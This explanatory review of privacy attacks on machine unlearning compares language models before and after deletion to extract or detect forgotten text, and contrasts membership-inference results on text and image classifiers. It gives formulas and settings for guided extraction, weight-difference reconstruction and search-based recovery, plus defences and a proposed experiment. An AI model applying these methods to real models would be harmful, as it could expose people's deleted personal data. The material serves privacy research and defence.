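| Next token | Old model | Retrained model | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0.060 | 0.062 | 1.0 |
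| 9 March | 0.030 | 0.003 | 10 |
| 4 July | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.9 |
| 2 June | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

Both models answer "1 January" under greedy decoding, and an observer can't tell from either column alone that 9 March is the true date. The last column shows this because the retrained model provides the baseline that the observer otherwise lacks in case B.

### The first attacks on updated models

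Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, studied models that developers retrain regularly, such as those in phone keyboards. They scored a string of n tokens by adding up how much each token's probability differs between a model trained with some extra data and one trained without it:

score = Σ [p_with(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − p_without(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)]

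A beam search then looked for the strings with the highest scores. A second version of the score divides each difference by p_without, so it is less affected by random differences between training runs. For 9 March, the first version gives 0.027 and the second gives 9.

The search needed no information about the extra data. It recovered some five-word canaries even when they made up only about one in a million training tokens. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained one model on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase occurs six times in the messages and never in the comments. A similar search using only the updated model didn't rank it in the top 10,000.

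Other results were less reliable. "Saudi troops surrounded village" also scored well, but the messages never contain that phrase, only similar ones. An attacker without the messages couldn't tell whether a phrase was an exact quotation or a blend of similar phrases.

These experiments added data, but deleting the messages and retraining from scratch would produce the same kind of model pair. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore warned that honouring a deletion request could expose the deleted data. Their recurrent networks and transformers were far smaller than current language models.

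### Using the old model to guide the new one

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into an extraction attack on larger models. The attacker knows how each forgotten text begins and can get both models' scores for every possible next token, either by running downloaded weights or through an interface that returns the scores.

The method treats the old model as a blend of the new model and q, the distribution of the forgotten text:

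p_old ∝ p_new^(1−λ) × q^λ

where λ is larger if the old model trained on the forgotten text for longer. Taking logarithms and solving for q gives, up to a constant,

log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new), with w = 1/λ

At w = 1 this is the old model, and larger values exaggerate the change between the models. At w = 2, each token's score is p_old² / p_new, which comes to 0.30 for 9 March and 0.058 for 1 January. The attack therefore produces 9 March, the correct birthday, although neither model would on its own.

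Exaggerating the change can also promote nonsense. A token whose probability fell from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴ would score 1 and rank above 9 March. To prevent this, the attack considers only tokens whose probability in the old model is at least γ times that of the old model's top token. Wu and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁵, so the cut-off in the example is 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the nonsense token is excluded.

They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles, TOFU's invented authors, or biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. They then started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on all but a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the question for TOFU and the first half of each text for the other datasets. The table gives the percentage of continuations for which the output contained every word of the true text in the right order.

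| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

They also generated 1,000 fictional patient records and removed 100. An attacker who knew a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit could extract 14% of the removed records using only the model from before unlearning, and 21% using the models from before and after.

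Using the second model as well improves recovery, but the gain varies widely. For Llama 2 7B on the news articles, most of the text the attack recovered could be extracted from the old model alone. The gain also shrank as the old model trained for longer and memorised more. The old-model baseline used a single greedy continuation. Repeated sampling would probably have found more of the text, though the attacker would then have to identify the correct sample.

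### Why retraining does not prevent the attack

Exact retraining removes the text's influence from the new model, but it can't change copies of the old one. The attack recovers the text from the old model's memory and uses the retrained model only as a baseline. Similarly, comparing the old and new editions of a telephone directory reveals who has left.

The "new model only" column supports this explanation. Retrained models produced at most 1.3% of the continuations, which is about what predictable wording and overlap with the retained data might explain. The attack therefore shows that publishing a retrained model can make it easier to extract the deleted text from the older model, but it is not evidence that retraining failed to remove that text.

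This attack recovers more text after exact retraining than after inexact unlearning. With Phi-1.5 on TOFU, combining the models raised extraction from 7.0% to 12.0% after exact retraining, but only to 7.3% after gradient ascent (GA) and 9.0% after GA+GDR. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to general damage from inexact unlearning, which changes many predictions unrelated to the forgotten text. They also used a lower w for the inexact methods (1.2 instead of 2.0), which keeps the output closer to the old model's and may explain part of the gap.

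### The Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack

Du and colleagues, who also designed the U-LiRA+ test, attacked pairs of text classifiers, one from before unlearning and one from after, in two ways. In their black-box attack, the attacker already has a text and tries to determine whether the developer unlearned it. In the simplest form of this attack, the attacker sees one number from each model, such as the loss on the text, and concludes that the text was unlearned if the number has changed by more than a threshold.

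On one dataset, with Pythia-1.4b, this simple rule flagged about 28 of 32 unlearned texts after full retraining, with one false alarm. After GA it flagged only about five. But when the attacker used the log-odds of the correct label instead of the loss, the rule flagged about four after retraining and 18 after GA. If the attacker had chosen the best score for each method, retraining would have been the most exposed in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. This is probably because retraining changes the loss on other texts relatively little, so the unlearned ones stand out.

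A stronger attacker sees the scores for every label, knows the model's design and has similar data for training shadow models. This attacker fits a separate classifier for each text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 13% to 19% of the unlearned texts in the same dataset, depending on the model and unlearning method.

The white-box attack reconstructs the text from the two sets of weights. After a few small unlearning steps, the difference between the old and unlearned weights roughly indicates the gradient of the forgotten text. The attacker starts with random vectors in place of the tokens, computes the change that unlearning them would cause, and adjusts them to minimise

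1 − cos(computed change, actual change)

where the cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction. Extra constraints keep the vectors close to those of real tokens, and at the end the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest token. Du and colleagues adapted the method from an attack on images.

When one text out of 1,000 had been unlearned, the attack recovered 66% to 82% of its words from Pythia-1.4b and 15% to 47% from OPT-1.3b. For example, after unlearning with GA, it recovered all but the last word of "strict timelines? more like stress recipes" and added "nowadays". Unlearning several texts together made reconstruction much harder. With GA on Pythia, the share of words recovered fell from 81% for one text to 33% for two and 19% for eight.

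Du and colleagues tested reconstruction only on short texts and only after inexact unlearning. Reconstruction would probably fail after full retraining, because the weight difference would reflect an entire training run rather than a few steps on the forgotten text.

### Reconstruction without a known beginning

In October, *TRACE* (2026) extended reconstruction to models that generate text, again using both sets of weights. The attacker first compares the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. Inexact unlearning often changes only the embeddings of tokens in the text it trains on, so the changed ones form a shortlist of words. A search then assembles the shortlisted tokens into sentences, preferring those with a high value of

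(P_new − P_old) / P_old^A

where P is the sentence's perplexity in each model. The numerator rewards text that became less probable, and the denominator penalises text that the old model found implausible. A grows with the length of the sentence, so the search tolerates odd openings but not odd sentences.

When Llama 2 7B had unlearned eight news sentences at a time, the search recovered 92% to 96% of them in full, depending on the unlearning method. A version guided only by the old model's perplexity recovered 14% to 38%. Unlearning 128 sentences together lowered the search's recovery rate to about 74%, a much smaller drop than in Du and colleagues' experiment. The old models had trained on the sentences five times, and the search worked less well when they had trained on them fewer times.

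Exact retraining gave far more protection than NPO here. For the smaller TinyLlama, trained for four passes, the attack recovered 51% of the sentences after unlearning with NPO, or 28% if the attacker could read only token probabilities. After exact retraining it recovered 5%, and some of that may have come only from what the old model had memorised, without the comparison.

Wu and colleagues get the opposite result because their attacker already knows the beginning of the text and needs the unlearned model to behave normally otherwise. *TRACE* has to find the text first, and inexact unlearning makes that easier by changing a few embeddings and singling out the forgotten sentences. Neither exact nor inexact unlearning is safer against every attacker who has both versions of the model.

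### When an attacker could have both versions

The threat is most realistic for models with downloadable weights. A developer can replace the file on its website but can't recall copies people have already saved. Phone keyboards pose a similar problem because some users are slow to install updates. Inside a company, engineers and auditors may have access to old versions the developer keeps in case an update goes wrong.

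Saved outputs are less useful than a saved model. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have stored the old model's token scores during an earlier extraction attempt. But the guided attack needs the old model's scores after every token it generates, so the stored scores no longer apply once its output differs from the continuation the attacker recorded. They would still be enough to check a known string or to find a birthday that is a single token.

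An online service creates the same risk if it keeps both versions available and returns token probabilities. The final version of Wu and colleagues' paper, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, limits its claim to settings that expose both models' scores. Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* that text-prediction services often show only the most probable continuation. If a service samples its answers, an attacker could estimate the probabilities by repeating the same prompt. In the birthday example, 1,000 samples from each version would contain about 30 mentions of 9 March before unlearning and three after. Recovering a long passage this way would take far more queries.

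Outsiders can't run these attacks if the developer unlearned the text before releasing any version of the model, because they have no earlier version to compare. The same is true of a private model if nobody outside the company ever queried the earlier version. In either case, an attacker would have only the unlearned model to work with.

### Defences and their costs

Hiding the deletion among other changes offers little protection. Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated text as they removed, which more than doubled the computation needed for training, but extraction fell only slightly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues likewise found that adding public data when retraining from scratch hardly changed the canaries' scores.

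Adding noise during training works better but makes the model worse. Differential privacy limits each example's effect on training by capping its gradient and adding noise. In Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' experiment, it reduced one canary's score from 3.94 to 0.0005, but next-word accuracy fell from about 23% to 12%. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler form of noise. With enough of it, extraction fell to roughly the level possible with the old model alone, but the new model was barely better on the retained data than before fine-tuning.

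Training the model further before release is a defence with smaller drawbacks. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained an updated model on more public data and withheld the intermediate version, a canary's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. Against *TRACE*, fine-tuning on up to 500 retained examples helped only partly. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits left the share of sentences recovered in full unchanged at 95%.

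A service can also return only the most probable tokens. This made Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' attack less effective without harming the predictions users saw. However, they truncated the output of the model that contained the private text. After a deletion, that is the old model, which the attacker may have in full. If a token disappears from the new model's list, the attacker can still tell that its probability has fallen.

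For a hosted model, the most direct protection is to withdraw the old version when the new one goes live and restrict access to stored copies, though this makes audits and rollbacks harder. Processing deletion requests in large batches would also make each text harder to reconstruct, but people would wait longer for their data to be deleted.

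## Why attack results differ between text and image classifiers

A language model can output the text its developer tried to remove. An image classifier outputs only a label such as "dog", usually with a probability for each possible label, so an attacker interested in an unlearned image must infer that the developer trained on it or try to reconstruct it. This difference explains why extraction is mainly a problem for text, but not why RULI detected up to 54% of unlearned 7-grams and far fewer unlearned images. Detection doesn't require the model to output anything it has memorised, and the text and image experiments differed in many other ways.

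### What one answer can reveal

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing classifiers, contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or about 24,600 bits. A label, one of ten possibilities, carries at most 3.3 bits. A string of seven tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 8 × 10³² possibilities, or 109 bits, and a language model can output the whole string in a single answer.

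Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, argue that unlearning is harder for language models than for classifiers because language models have more possible outputs. This is plausible for suppressing a fact, since a language model can reveal it in many different wordings. But having more possible outputs doesn't by itself make it easier to tell whether a developer once trained on a text.

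Reconstructing an image usually takes more access. The principle is clearest in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. If the developer deletes an example with inputs x and target y and then retrains, the weights θ change by

θ_old − θ_new = A⁻¹x (y − x·θ_old)

where A is the sum of the products xxᵀ over the retained examples. Multiplying the change by A gives x times a single number. An attacker who has both sets of weights and can estimate A from similar data therefore recovers the deleted example, except for its overall scale.

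Deep networks have no such exact formula. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 papers as evidence that attackers may be able to partly reconstruct deleted examples. At least one of those attacks requires the models from both before and after unlearning, according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. With a language model, one prompt to the unlearned version may be enough.

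### Reasons to expect a difference in detection

Most detection attacks on image classifiers use one number per image, the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A language model gives a probability for every token. Suppose token losses vary independently, and unlearning leaves each one half a standard deviation higher than in a model that never trained on the text. Adding up the losses of n tokens multiplies this shift by n but the standard deviation only by √n. Over seven tokens, the total shift is therefore 0.5 × √7, or about 1.3 standard deviations.

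| | One token | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best attack | 60% | 75% |
| Unlearned examples detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 3.4% | 16% |

Real tokens are not independent, because a model that gets the start of a memorised string right is more likely to get the rest right too. If the seven losses were perfectly correlated, they would provide no more information than one. The actual benefit is between that of one loss and that of seven independent losses, and depends on the string.

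Overlap between texts makes it harder to tell whether a model was trained on a particular sentence. A photograph is usually either in the training data or not, but parts of a sentence may occur in thousands of other documents, so a sentence the model never trained on can still resemble its training data. In RULI's text experiment, the unlearned and never-trained 7-grams shared about 54% of their individual tokens on average.

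Attack results also depend on the number of training passes. Researchers often train image classifiers for 50 passes or more, which gives a network many chances to memorise each picture. Fine-tuning a language model typically takes a few passes, and a pretraining document may appear only once. Summing over tokens should therefore make text easier to detect, while overlap and fewer passes should make it harder, so researchers have to measure the net effect experimentally.

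### What the image experiments found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, a common 18-layer image network, on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each classifier then separately unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Half served as shadow models and half as targets.

Before unlearning, a population attack and U-LiRA, which uses a separate rule for each example, were both right more than 78% of the time. The two unlearning methods that did best were Scrub and a sparsity method. Scrub pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close to the original's on other data. The sparsity method trains on the retained data with a penalty that drives many weights towards zero. Against these two methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which makes the unlearning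 look nearly successful.

The population attack was less than five percentage points better than guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, but its accuracy was still below about 65%. The population attack did worse even though the researchers fitted it to labelled outputs from the same model they were attacking. Its weakness was therefore using one rule for every image.

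These averages hide large differences between runs. Hayes and colleagues took one image that U-LiRA usually identified easily and unlearned it in 100 models that differed only in the order of the training data. In ten of them, the attack wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data. A failed attack on one unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that an individual image is safe.

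Unlearning can also make the retained images easier to identify as training data. After NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on retained data, the U-LiRA attack became more accurate on nearly 70% of the retained images. Xue and colleagues describe a further risk when someone can query the model before and after a deletion. Predictions tend to change less for retained images than for images the model never trained on, so comparing the two sets of predictions helps to tell these images apart.

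### Images chosen because they are hard to unlearn

The RULI paper deliberately looked for difficult cases. An ordinary membership inference attack with 256 shadow models first marked 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images as highly memorised, or "vulnerable". The paper calls images that this attack could barely detect "protected". The table gives the percentage of unlearned images that RULI detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. GA+ applies gradient ascent to the forget set and then trains on the retained data.

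| Unlearning method | Random images | Vulnerable images alone | Vulnerable images unlearned alongside protected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Scrub | 3% | 5% | 8.53% |
| GA+ | 7% | 6% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.48% |

For most methods, mixing the two kinds of image made the vulnerable ones easier to detect. The researchers suspect the cause is gradient averaging, which also makes strongly memorised text harder to unlearn. When they grouped images with similar levels of memorisation into the same batches, the detection rate for Scrub fell to 3%. A developer could group examples this way too, but measuring how strongly a model has memorised each one normally requires many extra models.

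They also tested a vision transformer, whose architecture is like a language model's, on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. After unlearning with Scrub, RULI detected 10.9% of vulnerable images that the researchers had inserted as canaries among other unlearned images, and 6.0% of random ones. A population attack detected only 1.0% of either kind.

One experiment with Scrub on CIFAR-10 varied the attack and the choice of images separately to test which mattered more. The results were averaged over ten runs.

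| Attack | Random images from one class | Vulnerable images, unlearned alongside protected ones |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | 1.13% | 8.6% |
| RULI | 1.7% | 11.8% |

Choosing vulnerable images raised the detection rate about sevenfold with either attack, while switching from U-LiRA to RULI raised it by less than 50% on those images. The 11.8% average is well above the 8.53% from a single run in the same setting, so small differences between published rates mean little. The detection rate also depends on tuning. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, settings with one fewer unlearning step raised it to 24.5%.

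### Setting the images beside the 7-grams

The text experiment used the same attack and reported the same measure, but little else matched.

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 22.75% (GA+), 8.53% (Scrub) | 10.9% (Scrub) | up to 54% (GA+GDR) |
| Model | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | Swin-small vision transformer, pretrained | Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, pretrained |
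| Training passes | 50 | 2 | 5, plus 2 on continuing prefixes |
| Target selection | Vulnerable images, unlearned alongside protected ones | Vulnerable images as canaries | Random 7-grams |
| Shadow models | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Signal | Rescaled probability of the correct label | Rescaled probability of the correct label | Loss over seven tokens |

Two of the differences should have helped the attacks on images. The researchers picked images that were already easy to detect, and they trained more shadow models. The 7-grams were random and still had the highest rate, so they may really have been easier to detect in this setting.

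But the unlearning method could account for a gap this large. On the same images, switching from Scrub to GA+ multiplied the detection rate by 2.7. The text figure is only 2.4 times the GA+ figure. The researchers didn't try Scrub on the 7-grams. The closest image counterpart of GA+GDR is probably NegGrad+, because both raise the loss on forgotten data while lowering it on retained data. Detection rates with NegGrad+ ranged from 4% to 21%, depending on which images the developer unlearned. The two passes on continuing prefixes may also have strengthened memorisation of the 7-grams.

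The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that, in both images and text, inexact unlearning can leave traces that a per-example attack finds but a population attack misses. It doesn't show that text generally leaks more than images, let alone two or five times as much.

Hayes and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that successful unlearning of language is "just as hard as vision" with the right attack. Their results support the general pattern, since weak attacks made unlearning look better than it was for both text and images, but they don't show that the two are equally hard. U-LiRA was about 80% accurate on the personal facts in PaLM 2, compared with less than about 65% on images after the best unlearning methods, but the language experiment didn't include those methods. Hayes and colleagues left out Scrub because it was designed for classifiers, and a poor result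 on text might have been an unfair test of it. The PaLM 2 examples were also ones the model had demonstrably memorised, whereas the images were random members of a class.

### A text model that only outputs labels

A language model trained to classify text is a useful middle case because it takes text as input but outputs a label. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026), Fu, Naderloui and colleagues ran the same attack on image classifiers and on Pythia-70m, one of the two models from the 7-gram experiment. They fine-tuned Pythia to classify either sentences into five labels (SST5) or news documents into 20 topics (News20).

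The attack compares the probabilities that the models from before and after unlearning assign to the correct label, and classifies each example as unlearned, retained or never in the training data. For example, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.99 for a retained example, 0.99 and 0.40 for an unlearned one, and 0.40 and 0.40 for one the model never trained on. Their difference separates the unlearned example from the other two, and their sum separates those two from each other. A small neural network learns the boundaries between the groups from shadow models.

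Fu and colleagues report an F1 score, which in this setting equals the share of examples the attack sorts correctly. Guessing would give 33%. Pythia's scores ranged from 59.5% to 73.7% across two text datasets and three unlearning methods, while ResNet-18's ranged from 56.9% to 95.6% across three image datasets and five methods. The text results fall within the range for images, so text input doesn't appear to make a model unusually vulnerable to the attack.

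Overfitting better explains the variation. For unlearning by exact retraining, the table compares the attack's score with the gap between the retrained model's accuracy on retained data and its accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Type | Accuracy gap, in percentage points | Examples sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | Images | 36 | 59.3% |
| News20 | Text | 39 | 64.1% |
| SST5 | Text | 53 | 73.7% |
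| CIFAR-100 | Images | 67 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Images | 87 | 92.5% |

The five datasets rank in the same order by accuracy gap as by attack score, with text and images mixed together. Five are too few to prove a general rule, and the networks differ. However, Fu and colleagues also varied overfitting directly on CIFAR-10. The attack sorted 37.5% of the examples correctly when both the original and unlearned models overfitted slightly, and 53.4% when both overfitted heavily.

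The kind of example had an even larger effect. When the unlearned CIFAR-10 images contained heavy random noise, the F1 score for the unlearned group was 98.4%, compared with 46.1% for the same images without the noise. In PaLM 2, the results for random strings also differed greatly from those for ordinary sentences. Comparing text with images can therefore amount to comparing unusual examples with ordinary ones.

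Returning only a label gives limited protection. When Fu and colleagues hid the probabilities, the attack on SST5 still sorted 66.3% of the examples correctly after retraining, because the label of a forgotten sentence often changes from correct to wrong. But the label can't reveal the sentence's wording, so an attacker must already have the sentence, whereas a language model that generates text might output it.

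The 73.7% score can't be compared directly with RULI's 54%, because the first is a three-way score with a 33% baseline and the second is a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Fu and colleagues' attacker also has access to the original model, which RULI's doesn't. Their experiment makes it less likely that text input explains the high rate for 7-grams, but it doesn't establish that generation is the explanation.

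### Text from pretraining

The text models in these experiments were fine-tuned on small datasets for several passes. Pretrained language models are much harder to attack, and in 2024 membership inference on them was often little better than guessing. Fu and colleagues cite research by Duan and others that attributes the poor results to the many n-grams shared by texts inside and outside the training data.

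Two stronger attacks have since beaten chance, the 2025 attack with 128 shadow models and the one in Cooper and colleagues' 2026 matched comparison. But the 2025 attack was often wrong even about the texts it ranked as most likely members, and the 2026 attack flagged only a small minority of training passages.

Both experiments tested models before any unlearning. The 54% rate for 7-grams is therefore a poor estimate for strings that appeared once in pretraining, because many of them may have been undetectable even before unlearning.

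Fu and colleagues suggest extending their attack to large language models by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train shadow models with less compute. This would suit tests of fine-tuning data but work less well for pretraining data. Every shadow model would start from weights that the target text had already influenced, so none could represent a model that had never trained on that text.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

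A fair test would give text and image models the same thing to memorise. Each training example could pair a photograph or a short passage with a random code of either one digit or seven, giving four versions of the experiment. A model trained on one-digit codes is a ten-class classifier, like those trained on CIFAR-10, while one trained on seven-digit codes has to generate a string. Because the codes are random, neither general knowledge nor overlapping text would help the model predict them.

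All four versions should use the same transformer, apart from the part that reads the input, and the same method for choosing targets. The researchers would train each version until an attack detected the same share of members before unlearning. Training every version for the same number of passes would not be enough, because one kind of input may be easier to memorise. They would then apply the same unlearning method at several strengths and compare the versions at strengths that reduced performance on the retained examples equally.

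RULI would need the same number of shadow models in each version. With 2,500 never-trained examples, the cut-off for a 1% false-positive rate would depend on 25 of them, rather than on two or three, as in the 7-gram experiment. Several independent runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

The seven-digit models would allow a second check, comparing an attack that uses the loss on the first digit alone with one that uses the summed loss over all seven. If only the sum made detection easier, the advantage would come from having more measurements, not from generated text being harder to unlearn.

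If seven-digit codes were easier to detect than one-digit codes for both photographs and passages, the longer output would be a likely cause of the difference in published results. If passages were easier to detect than photographs at both lengths, the text input would be the more likely cause. If all four detection rates were similar, the best explanation for the published difference would be differences in unlearning methods, choice of targets and amount of overfitting.
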